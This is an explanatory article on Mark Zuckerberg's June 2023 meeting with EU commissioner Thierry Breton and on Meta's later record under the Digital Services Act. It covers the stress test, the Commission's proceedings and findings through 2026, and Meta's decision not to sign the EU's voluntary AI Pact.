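# Mark Zuckerberg's June 2023 meeting with Thierry Breton, and what Meta later did about the EU's content and AI rules

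## What was said at the meeting in Menlo Park

On 23 June 2023 Thierry Breton, the European Union's commissioner for the internal market, met Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook and Instagram's owner, Meta, at its headquarters in Menlo Park, California. They had two new EU laws in particular to discuss. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers how online platforms handle illegal content and risks to their users, would bind the largest platforms from late August. The AI Act was still a draft. Breton said afterwards that Meta had agreed to a voluntary test of its readiness for the DSA, and that he and Zuckerberg were "aligned" on AI regulation. Meta said it supported the objectives of the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme in which companies would start meeting the AI Act's requirements before they became binding.

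Over the three years after the meeting, Meta did not join the AI Pact, refused to sign a code of practice for general-purpose AI models, and signed a different code on marking AI-generated content. Whether any of this broke a promise depends on what Meta promised in June 2023, and there is less public evidence of that than the headlines at the time implied.

### The visit and the laws behind it

Breton trained as a computer engineer, was France's minister for the economy, finance and industry from 2005 to 2007, and ran a large European technology company from 2009 to 2019, according to *Thierry Breton*, a profile by the Brussels think tank Bruegel. As a European commissioner, he became the public face of the EU's technology rules. He had left the Commission by September 2024, when Nusca (2024) called him "a Musk nemesis." Late in 2025, the US State Department banned him from travelling to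 the United States over his role as commissioner (The Irish Times, 2026).

On a two-day trip to California, Breton opened the Commission's first office in Silicon Valley and set out to "prep tech giants" for the new rules, in the words of The Next Web's *EU plants flag in Silicon Valley ahead of big tech crackdown* (2023). On 22 June he met Elon Musk and Linda Yaccarino, Twitter's owner and chief executive, at the company, where EU officials ran a "stress test", a rehearsal of how Twitter would cope with the DSA. The next day he met Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

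Twitter set a low standard of comparison for Meta. It had quit the EU's voluntary code on disinformation the month before. After Twitter's stress test, Breton acknowledged a "strong commitment" to comply but added that "work needs to continue", according to Chan's *Europe just stress-tested Twitter and found it wanting* (2023). He also told Musk to find enough additional resources "to bridge the gap" wherever Twitter's technology was not ready, according to Agence Europe's *Thierry Breton calls on Twitter to strengthen its resources* (2023).

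This was urgent because the DSA would apply to the biggest platforms from 25 August, nine weeks after the Meta meeting. They would then be legally required to fight disinformation. Platforms would also have to stop targeting certain advertisements at children, or at anyone on the basis of ethnicity, political views or sexual orientation, according to CGTN's *EU, Meta agree to July stress test on EU online content rules*. A company that seriously broke the law risked a fine of up to six percent of its annual turnover and, if it persisted, a ban from the EU as a last resort.

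The second law on the agenda was the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law. It places extra duties on "gatekeepers", very large companies whose platforms other businesses need to reach customers. Companies had until 3 July 2023 to report whether they met the gatekeeper thresholds. The law became fully applicable to most gatekeepers on 7 March 2024, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Meta's Second DMA Compliance Workshop*.

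The AI Act was much further from taking effect. The Commission had proposed it in April 2021, and the member states had agreed on their position in December 2022. On 14 June 2023, nine days before the Menlo Park meeting, the European Parliament adopted its version, and the three institutions began negotiating a common text that night.

All three worked from what the EU calls a risk-based approach, which sets stricter rules for AI systems with more dangerous uses. Breton (2023) gave examples in *Artificial intelligence*, a statement he published on 18 June. The EU would ban social scoring, which rates citizens using data captured without their knowledge. Software that reads X-rays would need certification before use, "a bit like approving a car model". Programs that generate text, pictures or voices would have to meet transparency obligations, and most other applications, which he called risk-free,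 would face few obligations or none.

Parliament had added rules to this scheme that mattered to Meta. According to *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (Meyer, 2023), Parliament's version would require providers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many purposes) to assess and reduce a model's risks before releasing it, whatever people later used it for. Providers would also have to label the content the model generated and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in its training data. Parliament also wanted to class social media recommendation systems, which decide much of what people see on Facebook and Instagram, as high-risk, alongside AI used in critical infrastructure.

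### Breton's account

Nearly everything known about the conversation comes from Breton, who posted about it on Twitter the same day. In the post, reproduced in a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, he called the meeting a "productive discussion" on "EU digital rules: DSA, DMA & AI Act", mentioned that 1,000 Meta employees were working on the DSA, and wrote, "We agreed to do a 'stress test' in July." He listed the AI Act as a topic but reported no outcome on it. The Commission's register of meetings, as reproduced in LobbyFacts' *Meta Platforms Ireland Limited and its various subsidiaries*, gives the subject only as "DMA, DSA, AI".

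Breton told reporters that Zuckerberg "was very involved and knew exactly where we stand", according to an AFP report in Malay Mail. He added, "Now we expect the promising commitments I heard today to translate into results." He said he would be "particularly vigilant" about disinformation and child protection.

Breton pressed Zuckerberg to put more resources into fighting disinformation, especially Russian disinformation aimed at Eastern Europe about the war in Ukraine. He also raised a Wall Street Journal report from that month that Instagram was the main platform on which paedophile networks promoted and sold images of abuse. He had already responded to the report by demanding immediate action and warning of heavy sanctions after 25 August if Meta could not show what it was doing. The register shows that two members of his staff met Meta in Brussels on 27 June, four days after the Menlo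 Park meeting, to discuss the protection of minors. None of the press reports mentions a specific measure that Zuckerberg offered on disinformation or child protection, so it is hard to say what the "promising commitments" were, apart from the test.

The Bloomberg report, republished in full by Gulf News as *Zuckerberg, Altman offer support for EU regulation of AI*, gives the most detail on the DSA test. Zuckerberg agreed to hold it in mid-July. Breton thought Meta was already well prepared; the company had presented "a lot of information" about its work on the DSA and was happy to take the test "not to forget anything". Zuckerberg was also interested in a later test of how Meta's platforms would handle the DMA, but the report doesn't say he agreed to one and gives no date for it. Earlier that week, on 19 June, he had met Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's competition chief. *Zuckerberg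 Meta Meeting*, a records request by Stolton (2023), shows that meeting, and the register lists the DMA as its subject.

The figure of 1,000 employees deserves some caution because every version of it comes from Breton, who must have got it from Meta. Breton wrote "1000" in his post, Bloomberg reported "roughly 1,000" and AFP reported "more than 1,000". Nobody broke the figure down into lawyers, engineers and content moderators, or separated people who worked on the DSA full-time from those who spent only part of their time on it. Large technology companies had been cutting staff at the time, including moderators.

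Breton told reporters that he and Zuckerberg were "aligned" on the EU's AI regulation and agreed on the risk-based approach and on measures like watermarking. Watermarking embeds a signal in AI-generated content so that software can later recognise it as artificial. The reports do not say whether Zuckerberg favoured a legal duty to watermark or merely thought it a good idea.

On Monday 26 June, Breton discussed the platforms' response to the DSA on the French radio station France Inter. "They are not dragging their feet," he said, and "They have committed themselves," according to Digital Watch's *DW Weekly #117* (2023). The newsletter also reports that Zuckerberg had impressed him by recognising all the articles of the law and being enthusiastic about it.

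### Meta's account

Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, called the conversation "constructive" and wrote that Meta had invited Breton's officials to Dublin "to see how we're stress testing our processes". Breton had described a test that Meta would undergo. Clegg's wording differs slightly and suggests that the officials would watch Meta test itself. Both sides spoke publicly about the test, and AFP also reported that it would take place in July at Meta's European headquarters in Dublin.

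About AI, Clegg wrote that Meta had "shared our support for the objectives of the AI Pact". He added that the company still needed "to study the details", but that it saw why technology firms should be open about their work on AI and collaborate with governments and civil society. The statement did not commit Meta to anything or show whether it intended to join, though there was not yet much to commit to. Breton had announced on 18 June that he was going to California to discuss the pact with Zuckerberg and Altman, but he had also said that it would follow the final text of the AI Act, which did not yet exist.

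Clegg, as quoted by Bloomberg, does not mention the AI Act, the risk-based approach or watermarking. Breton is the only source for the claim that Zuckerberg agreed on all three.

### Who offered support

Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg, Altman Offer Support for EU Regulation of AI* (2023) opens by reporting that both chief executives expressed "support for government oversight". The Decoder's *Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman support EU AI Act* makes a more specific claim in its headline and first sentence, that the two men support the AI Act. Its only evidence for Zuckerberg's support is that Breton's discussions with him "suggested alignment" with the risk-based approach.

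The headline has a basis in Altman's own words. He agreed with the EU's approach and praised the European institutions for their "foresight on taking this issue so seriously". He told Breton that OpenAI looked forward to "offering a European service in compliance with the European market". He was friendlier than a few weeks before, when he had said of the AI Act that "if we can't comply we will cease operating", a threat he soon withdrew. But his praise named no provision of the draft. In his post about their meeting, Breton wrote that he looked forward to "pursuing our discussions" on watermarking, which suggests that they had not finished them.

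The Bloomberg, AFP and Reuters reports do not quote Zuckerberg. They rely on Breton's account of Zuckerberg's position, and "aligned" is Breton's word. Breton had an interest in reporting agreement. He was trying to recruit companies to the AI Pact and had just called on Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act within months, and the apparent agreement of Meta's chief executive would help with both. His account may still be accurate. Meta did not publicly contradict it in any of these reports, and Clegg's tone was warm.

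An official record might settle the matter. In December 2023 Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for every document on the meeting. The correspondence on his request, *Documents on meeting Zuckerberg/Breton in June*, shows that in January 2024 the Commission released a read-out of the conversation and a second document, but withheld some passages. It cited international relations, commercial interests and decisions still in progress, including the negotiations on the AI Act, so at least part of the withheld text concerned AI. Fanta appealed on 29 January, arguing that the Commission had not shown how disclosure would "seriously undermine" its decision-making, and the Commission then gave itself until 11 March to answer.

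Even if Breton's report is accurate, it doesn't establish what Zuckerberg was aligned with. Three versions of the AI Act were under discussion, and they differed most on the models that companies like Meta build. Endorsing a "risk-based approach" did not imply support for Parliament's version, because its opponents used the phrase too. Microsoft had urged the Commission in March to focus on "the risk of the applications and not on the technology", according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. OpenAI had made the same argument. The group points out that on this reading most duties would fall on whoever uses a model and few on the company that developed it. Someone could therefore sincerely endorse the risk-based approach and still want Parliament's chapter on foundation models removed.

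On 30 June, a week after the meeting, more than 150 executives published an open letter against the European Parliament's draft of the AI Act. *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a 'critical productivity gap'* (Shin, 2023) lists Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, among the signatories. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who helped organise the letter, said that its target was Parliament's move from a risk-based approach to a technology-based one. LeCun's signature did not make the letter company policy, and it does not contradict what Breton reported about Zuckerberg.

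Meta's lobbying of the member states is better evidence of the company's position. During the negotiations that followed, Meta sent governments a 134-page document in four columns. The first three set out the positions of the Commission, Parliament and the member states. The fourth, which in the negotiators' own working paper was for the agreed text, was headed "Meta's suggestion" and contained new wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles. Corporate Europe Observatory, which obtained lobbying papers from the Swedish government, says Meta objected to requiring developers to report the environmental impact of foundation models. Meta also opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training data, arguing that the AI Act was "not the right place to regulate copyright".

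## The stress test and Meta's record under the Digital Services Act

The stress test was the only thing discussed in Menlo Park that Meta definitely agreed to do. According to The Irish Times' *Big Tech braces for roll-out of EU’s Digital Services Act* (2023), the Commission had offered one to each of the 19 platforms that the DSA would bind first, those with more than 45 million users in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said the tests assessed whether a platform could "detect, address and mitigate systemic risks, such as disinformation". Systemic risks are harms that a very large service can cause across society, for instance to elections or children. The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess these risks every year and act against them, so the tests gave platforms practice in one of the law's main duties.

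### How the tests worked

Musk had agreed to Twitter's test in December 2022, and Commission officials ran it six months later at the company's San Francisco headquarters. Chan describes a mock exercise on protecting children and handling disinformation, under both normal and extreme conditions. Breton went over the results with Musk and Yaccarino, then said in a short statement that Twitter "has identified the key areas on which it needs to focus", without naming them. Twitter said it was "on track to be ready".

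Commission staff then carried out the stress test at TikTok's Dublin offices on 17 July 2023, and Breton gave the results to its chief executive, Shou Chew, the next day, according to Fung (2023), in *TikTok ‘stress test’ shows it’s not ‘fully ready’*. Breton credited TikTok with changing its recommendation algorithms and transparency procedures, but said that "more work is needed to be fully ready for the compliance deadline".

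In slides dated that day and titled a "readiness overview for the European Commission", TikTok told officials that it had "refreshed" its Community Guidelines, the rules on what users may post, and had given its moderation teams new policies and procedures. The slides come from the House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026), a staff report from a Republican-led committee of the US House of Representatives, which had subpoenaed the technology companies. A TikTok spokesperson likewise described the day as a "constructive meeting" at which the company had updated the Commission on its progress, according to Silicon Republic's *TikTok is not compliant with upcoming EU digital rules, test shows* (2023). At least part of the test therefore seems to have been a company describing its own preparations, which is milder than the name "stress test" suggests. In his public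 remarks on the two companies, Breton did not give a pass mark or list failings.

The DSA did not yet bind the platforms, so the Commission could not fine them for doing badly in the stress test. But the test showed the Commission, their future regulator, where they were weak. Breton said that officials would check after the summer whether TikTok had closed the gap, and he warned that it would be among the first companies they scrutinised under the new law.

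### Meta's test

By 24 August 2023, at least five platforms had taken the stress test: Meta's Facebook and Instagram, Twitter, TikTok and Snapchat. The Irish Times reported that the Commission said more work was needed in each case.

Much less is known about how Meta's stress test went. The August report gives no date for it. Clegg's invitation in June had suggested that the officials would watch Meta test itself, which was a fair description if the session resembled TikTok's. Breton commented publicly on Twitter's and TikTok's results, but he appears to have made no comparable statement about Meta's. The lack of a statement is not evidence that Meta did well or badly. The Commission's remark that more work was needed applied to every platform tested, so it is weak evidence about Meta in particular.

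An outside test the same week was less favourable to Meta. Eko, a campaigning non-profit, submitted 13 advertisements with harmful content to Facebook, including one that incited violence against immigrants and another that called for the assassination of a member of the European Parliament. Facebook approved eight of them within a day, and Eko withdrew them before anyone saw them. Meta replied that the sample was very small and did not represent the number of advertisements it reviews daily. This is true, but it doesn't explain why Meta's reviewers or software approved most of Eko's advertisements.

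### Disinformation

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, Breton acted on disinformation, one of the two subjects he had promised to watch closely. In a letter to Zuckerberg, which he shared on social media, he gave Meta 24 hours to show that it had taken "timely, diligent, and objective action" against disinformation about the attack. *Zuckerberg's Meta given 24-hour deadline by EU to take action* (Hogg, 2023) reports that Breton also told Zuckerberg to contact law enforcement and Europol, the EU's police agency, and warned of a fine. Breton raised elections too, saying the Commission knew of a "significant number of deepfakes and manipulated content" on Meta's platforms.

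Meta replied that it had quickly set up a special operations centre with fluent Hebrew and Arabic speakers and was working with fact-checkers in the region. The Commission did not immediately answer when Hogg asked what content Breton had in mind and on which of Meta's platforms. Musk had received a similar letter that week and asked Breton to list the violations in public.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings on 30 April 2024 over Meta's handling of deceptive advertising and political content, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU probes Meta’s political-content policies* (2024). The case also covered Meta's tools for reporting illegal content and appealing against moderation decisions, and the lack of a tool for outsiders to monitor political debate and elections in real time.

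Formal proceedings mean that the Commission suspects a breach. If its investigation supports the suspicion, it can issue preliminary findings, which are its provisional view. The company may then inspect the file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. The Commission can decide that the company broke the law and impose a fine only after these steps. It can instead accept commitments from the company and make them legally binding.

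By the end of November 2026, the Commission had not issued preliminary findings on disinformation. It was still investigating that issue, along with the visibility of political content and the missing monitoring tool. *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* ("Meta makes superficial improvements"; Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that the Commission said it had no sufficiently robust commitments from Meta on these points.

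### Child protection

The Commission opened a separate case on child protection on 16 May 2024 and reached its first preliminary findings on 29 April 2026. Meta's terms set a minimum age of 13 for Facebook and Instagram. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission took the provisional view that Meta's measures to enforce that limit seemed ineffective and that the company had failed to assess and reduce the risks to younger children. Evidence from across the EU suggests that roughly 10 to 12 percent of children under 13 actively use one or both platforms, according to The Paypers' *EU finds Meta in breach of DSA over minor access failures*.

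The weakness is that Facebook and Instagram mainly rely on users to state their own age, as The Next Web's *Meta found in breach of EU law* explains. The month before, the Commission had issued preliminary findings against four pornography sites that let in visitors who clicked to confirm they were over 18. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president now responsible for enforcing the DSA, said that Facebook and Instagram "are doing very little" to keep young children out and that terms and conditions should not be "mere written statements", according to OPB's *EU says Meta is failing to keep underage users off Facebook* (2026).

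On 10 July 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings objecting to Instagram and Facebook's use of infinite scroll, autoplay videos, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. It provisionally found that Meta had not properly assessed how this "addictive design" affects users' physical and mental wellbeing, including that of minors and vulnerable adults, and that its existing safeguards had failed (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). These findings could cost Meta more than the ones about age limits because they concern features that keep all users, including adults, on the platforms.

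### Reporting tools and scam advertisements

The Commission issued its first preliminary findings in the April 2024 case on 24 October 2025. The largest platforms must give researchers access to public data, and the Commission provisionally found that Meta and TikTok had both set up procedures that left researchers with partial or unreliable data, as Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* explains. The other preliminary findings, which concerned only Meta, were that users could not easily report illegal content on Facebook or Instagram, or effectively contest Meta's moderation decisions, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025).

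The Commission thought that the reporting process had unnecessary steps and used "dark patterns", designs that mislead people or wear them down. As a result, Meta's system for flagging and removing illegal content, including child sexual abuse material, "may be ineffective". This finding is probably the closest to the Instagram problem that Breton had raised with Zuckerberg. Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

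Meta then offered to change the process, and on 30 November 2026 the Commission made its commitments binding, with four months to carry them out. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) gives the details:

- Users will reach the reporting tool within two clicks. It had taken between 11 and 20.
- They will choose from common categories of illegal content, such as fraud, and will no longer have to supply a legal explanation.
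- Meta will fill in details it already has, such as the user's name and the address of the post, and will drop prompts urging people to consult a lawyer before they report.
- People who appeal against a moderation decision will get a text box to explain why, and will be able to attach up to three files.

These were the first commitments the Commission had accepted from Meta under the DSA, and they spared the company a possible fine on these points. The Commission told Ströbele Romero that closing this part of the case did not mean that Meta complied with all the rules on reporting, and that it could open new proceedings. The commitments also don't settle what happens once a complaint arrives. Martha Dimitratou of Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, said it had documented more than 700 reports across Europe that year, over 360 of them in EU countries, and that account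 holders' attempts to get redress under the DSA had largely failed. Dimitratou wants to know who will read the new attachments and how much of the process Meta will automate, and is asking for deadlines for restoring wrongly suspended accounts.

Three days later, on 3 December, the Commission issued new preliminary findings in the same case, about scam advertisements. It said millions of them had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and falsely suggest that they had profited from an investment. People who clicked typically landed on a fraudulent page that might ask for their payment details. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified the risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first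 four annual risk assessments. The first assessment dates from 2023, the year of the stress test. The Commission suggested that Meta verify advertisers' identities, detect the fake accounts behind the scams and exchange warnings with banks.

Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it fights scams and the criminals behind them, according to the Associated Press, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

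As of early December 2026, none of the preliminary findings against Meta appeared to have led to a fine or a final decision that it broke the DSA. The Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, when it fined X (formerly Twitter) €120 million.

### The American objection

Some American officials and legislators see all this cooperation, including the voluntary kind, as pressure on speech. The House Judiciary Committee traces its interest to a letter that Breton sent Musk in August 2024, hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump live on X. Breton warned of "spillovers" into the EU and wrote that the Commission would not hesitate to "make full use" of its toolbox. Trump was then running for president, and it is hard to read the letter as a neutral reminder of the law. The Commission played the letter down, saying Breton had sent it without approval. Later that month, Breton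 told the committee that the DSA applies only in the EU.

The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025) argued that the DSA compels censorship worldwide. The committee's Democrats replied in *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)* that the law requires companies to remove illegal content, much as US law does with child sexual abuse material and copyrighted works.

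On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred Breton from the United States, along with four Europeans from groups that campaign against online hate and disinformation. Secretary of State Marco Rubio accused the five of "organized efforts to coerce American platforms", and a colleague called Breton the "mastermind" of the DSA, according to DW. Breton asked whether "McCarthy's witch hunt" was back and noted that 90 percent of the European Parliament had voted for the law, as Newswav's *US visa ban targets former EU Commissioner Breton* reports. The EU condemned the bans, asked Washington to explain them and said it might respond to defend its right to make its own rules, according to Particle News' *US bars five European figures over alleged online censorship*.

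The committee's second report, from February 2026, disputes the word "voluntary", citing documents. In an internal email of 22 June 2023, the day of Twitter's stress test, Google staff wrote that they did not "really have a choice" about taking part in groups set up under the EU's disinformation code. That November the Commission told Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok that it "regretted to see a substantial drop in engagement" at meetings of one such group. According to Meta's notes of a meeting in March 2024, a senior official said that platforms could depart from the Commission's election guidelines only if their alternatives were "equal or better". Companies evidently felt that staying away would have consequences for them.

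The evidence about the stress tests is weaker. The committee treats TikTok's slides as a sign that the company had rewritten its rules with the Commission in mind, and argues that because those rules apply worldwide, a European law changed what Americans could post. But TikTok was preparing for a law that would bind it within weeks, and it would have had to do so even without a test. Platforms also seem to have been able to decline the test. Reuters could count only five of the 19 platforms as having taken part by late August, and two of the 19, Amazon and Zalando, were contesting in court whether they belonged on the list.

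The Commission rejected the second report's accusation that it had interfered in national elections. French fact-checkers at TF1 Info found that the report confused recommendations with legal obligations, according to Particle News' *House Judiciary report says EU’s DSA reaches beyond Europe*. In one of its examples, from Slovakia, the Commission had flagged 63 TikTok accounts. TikTok checked them against its own hate-speech rules and banned 19.

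## The AI Pact that Meta did not join

The AI Pact, the other voluntary scheme that came up in Menlo Park, was then a month old and little more than an idea. Breton had announced it on 24 May 2023 after meeting Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in Brussels. ChatGPT had set off a rush of new AI products, but the AI Act included a grace period and might take up to three years to apply in full. Breton said he and Pichai agreed "we cannot afford to wait until AI regulation actually becomes applicable", according to Liboreiro (2023), in *'We can't afford to wait'*. He wanted all the major AI companies to take part, European or not. He told a parliamentary committee that the pact would follow the "broad outlines" of the Act and might include labelling AI systems, but he gave few other details. Google did not immediately comment, so the public learned of this agreement from Breton, as it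 did of the one with Zuckerberg a month later.

### What signatories promised

In November 2023, the Commission first invited companies to express interest in the AI Pact, and about 700 had done so by September 2024, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon among first AI Pact signatories* (Kroet, 2024). The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Commission's AI Office, which helps carry out the Act, drafted a set of pledges and revised them after hearing from interested organisations.

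Any organisation can take part in the AI Pact's network, which mostly means attending webinars and exchanging advice. Companies can also sign the pact's pledges, which Meta chose not to do. In press reports, "joining" the AI Pact means signing these pledges.

The pledge text, published by the EU AI Office (2024), has three core commitments that every signatory accepts:

- It will adopt a strategy for governing AI, to encourage the use of AI in the organisation and prepare to comply with the AI Act.
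- It will identify, as far as feasible, the AI systems it provides or uses in areas that the Act would treat as high-risk. Education, employment and policing are examples.
- It will promote AI literacy among its staff and others who handle AI systems on its behalf.

Signatories can add commitments from a longer list. Developers can promise to look for foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, to use high-quality training and testing data, and to keep logs that make a system's behaviour traceable. Companies that use AI can promise to explain decisions that harm someone's interests, and to tell workers when they introduce AI systems in the workplace. Developers of generative AI can promise to mark its output with watermarks or other technical means. Breton said Zuckerberg had agreed with him on watermarking.

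The European Commission states on its page about the pact that none of the commitments are legally binding. Signatories only have to make "best efforts to meet or contribute to" even the core commitments, which lapse once the matching parts of the AI Act apply. The most demanding condition is probably that signatories must let the AI Office publish their commitments and must report on the results twelve months later.

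The text also leaves out the part of the AI Act that Meta had fought hardest. According to a footnote, codes of practice will deal with most of the requirements on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, such as large language models, and signatories should not include these requirements in their commitments. Signing would therefore not have committed Meta to anything on copyrighted training data.

Some accounts describe the pact as much stricter than it is. *X, Meta and Apple refuse to sign European Commission's AI Pact* (Bustamante, 2024) says that signatories would have to prohibit certain biometric systems and respect copyright law in their training data, but the pledge text contains neither requirement.

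### Meta's position from 2023 to 2024

Meta publicly became much more critical of EU regulation between June 2023, when Clegg expressed support for the pact's objectives, and September 2024, when companies signed the pact. But most of its complaints were about privacy law, not the AI Act.

The executives' letter of 30 June 2023, which LeCun signed, is less hostile to regulation than its reputation suggests. It says authorities must enforce a duty of care in developing models, standard labelling of AI-generated content, and safety testing before release. It opposes writing detailed rules for generative AI into law, and proposes that the law set out only "broad principles in a risk-based approach" and leave the rest to a body of experts. Breton had reported similar views from Zuckerberg a week earlier. Meta did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the letter, according to the copy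 of the Reuters report in the Lincoln Daily News.

That November, before an international summit on AI safety in Britain, Clegg compared fears about AI to past "moral panic" over video games and bicycles and warned against premature calls for regulation (Hogg, 2023, *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears*). His remarks concerned AI regulation in general.

In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold a multimodal version of Llama, its family of openly available AI models, from the EU because of the "unpredictable nature" of regulation there. A multimodal model can work with images, audio and video as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reports that the dispute was over the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Meta had planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts and had sent EU users more than two billion notifications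 offering a way to opt out. In June regulators ordered it to pause. Meta still intended to offer a larger, text-only Llama model in the EU, and it planned to launch the multimodal one in Britain, which has a nearly identical privacy law. Meta complained that EU regulators took much longer than British ones to interpret the law.

A month later Zuckerberg made the case himself in an Economist article written with Daniel Ek, the chief executive of Spotify. In *Mark Zuckerberg and Daniel Ek on Why Europe Should Embrace Open-Source AI*, Zuckerberg and Ek (2024) complained that although Meta had broken no law, regulators had told it to delay training because they could not agree among themselves. More broadly, they argued that regulating against known harms was necessary, but that "pre-emptive regulation of theoretical harms" from new technologies such as open-source AI would "stifle innovation".

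This article is better evidence of Zuckerberg's views than Breton's account from June 2023. It doesn't mention the AI Act by name, and regulating "known harms" is compatible with a risk-based law. But its argument against regulating theoretical harms would count against at least some of the Act's rules on GPAI models, which require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce risks that may never have caused damage.

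On 19 September, five days before Meta announced its decision on the pact, Zuckerberg and LeCun signed *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* (2024), an open letter from several dozen companies, researchers and institutions. Meta gathered the signatories and Zuckerberg paid to publish the letter in major newspapers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. The signatories blamed data protection authorities for "huge uncertainty" about the data that companies could use to train AI models. They asked for quick, consistent decisions under EU data rules, but not for changes to the AI Act.

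### The decision of September 2024

On Tuesday 24 September, the day before the Commission announced the first signatories, a Meta spokesperson said the company welcomed "harmonised EU rules" and was "focusing on our compliance work under the AI Act at this time". Reuters' *Meta will not immediately join EU's AI Pact ahead of new law* (2024) adds that Meta could join later, and *Apple and Meta snub AI safety pact* (Cuthbertson, 2024) quotes the company: "we don't rule out our joining the AI Pact at a later stage". The spokesperson also warned that the EU could miss out on a "once-in-a-generation opportunity", a phrase Zuckerberg and Ek had used in August.

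Journalists described this decision very differently. Reuters wrote that Meta "will not immediately join", Bloomberg that it was "spurning" the pledge, Cuthbertson that it had "rejected" the pact, and Bustamante that it had refused to sign. "Refused" suggests a final no, which Meta did not give. "Declined" is fair if it means that Meta turned down the invitation for the time being. "Did not immediately join" is closest to the company's own statement, but it also implies that Meta might soon sign, and there is no evidence that it did. By late July 2026, the Commission's list of signatories had grown to more than 230 companies and did not include Meta. The Commission warns that new signatories may take a while to appear, but a delay of nearly two years is unlikely. The list covers only the pledges, so it doesn't show whether Meta takes part in the wider network.

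Companies faced no penalty for staying out of the pact. Bloomberg's *Meta Spurns EU's Voluntary AI Safety Pledge Ahead of New Law* notes that the EU had a habit of naming and shaming companies that avoided its voluntary schemes, and quotes Breton's reaction when Twitter left the disinformation code in 2023: "you can run but you can't hide." The Commission was milder this time. Its spokesperson Thomas Régnier urged all companies to sign but said that "these are private companies and they are entitled to make their own decisions", according to Bustamante.

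Breton, who had thought of the pact and pressed Zuckerberg to support it, resigned on 16 September, nine days before the signing. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had asked France to withdraw him as its candidate for the next Commission. DW's *French EU commissioner quits after clash with von der Leyen* (2024) reports that he accused her of "questionable governance" in his resignation letter. Nothing in the public record suggests that his departure affected Meta's decision, though it may help to explain why the Commission's response was so mild.

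### Who signed and who stayed out

The first list had 115 signatories, according to Stieffatre in *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*, and included Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. More than half of the signatories took on optional pledges, the Commission said in *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024). In *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024), OpenAI said that it had signed only the three core commitments and that they matched its mission. Snap, which competes with Meta in social media, also signed, and told Kroet that its values were "fundamentally aligned" with the AI Act's objective.

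Apple, Mistral, Anthropic, TikTok and X were absent from the list of signatories. Mistral is a French AI company whose three founders had signed the June 2023 letter with LeCun. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that it would not sign the pledge, a firmer refusal than Meta's. Apple had been withholding AI features from the EU over regulatory concerns. The press reports include no explanation from Anthropic. Apple, Mistral and Anthropic were still not on the list in July 2026.

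Bloomberg suggested that Meta's open models might explain its decision. Anyone can adapt Llama for a new purpose with little control from Meta, which could make high-risk uses harder to identify. Mistral also releases open models, so the explanation fits both companies. But the core commitment covers only systems that a signatory itself provides or uses in high-risk areas, and only as far as feasible. The footnote also excludes the requirements on models like Llama from the pledges. Meta's statement did not mention open models.

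### Was compliance a substitute for signing?

The case against Meta is that it praised the pact's objectives when this committed it to nothing, then turned down a light pledge that its rivals accepted. Clegg had said in June 2023 that Meta needed to study the details, which turned out to be mild. Meta could have signed only the core commitments, as OpenAI did. Meta's stated reason for not signing, that it was busy working towards compliance with the AI Act, is also weak, because the first core commitment includes that same work. Google and Microsoft had to prepare for the same law, and both signed.

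Meta's defenders can reply that supporting a scheme's objectives is not a promise to join it, and that Clegg's reservation about the details made this clear. The pact had also lost much of its purpose by September 2024. Breton had proposed it as a stopgap when the law did not yet exist. By September the law was in force, with its rules on GPAI models due to apply in August 2025 and most of the rest a year later. A company that prepared properly for those dates would do much of what the core commitments describe, whether or not it signed them.

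The pact's results suggest that Meta's absence made little practical difference. In December 2025, a year after publishing the commitments, the Commission invited signatories to report their progress. The Commission's *AI Pact pledgers' achievements* says that all of them had "initiated internal processes" to meet the core commitments, which is a low standard. It also says that feedback from the pact informed a proposal to simplify the AI Act, so taking part may have given companies some influence over the rules.

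Compliance work did not fully replace signing, because signatories also made their commitments public and agreed to report on them. Meta's statement gave no details of its preparations, and the pact did not require any from a company that had not signed.

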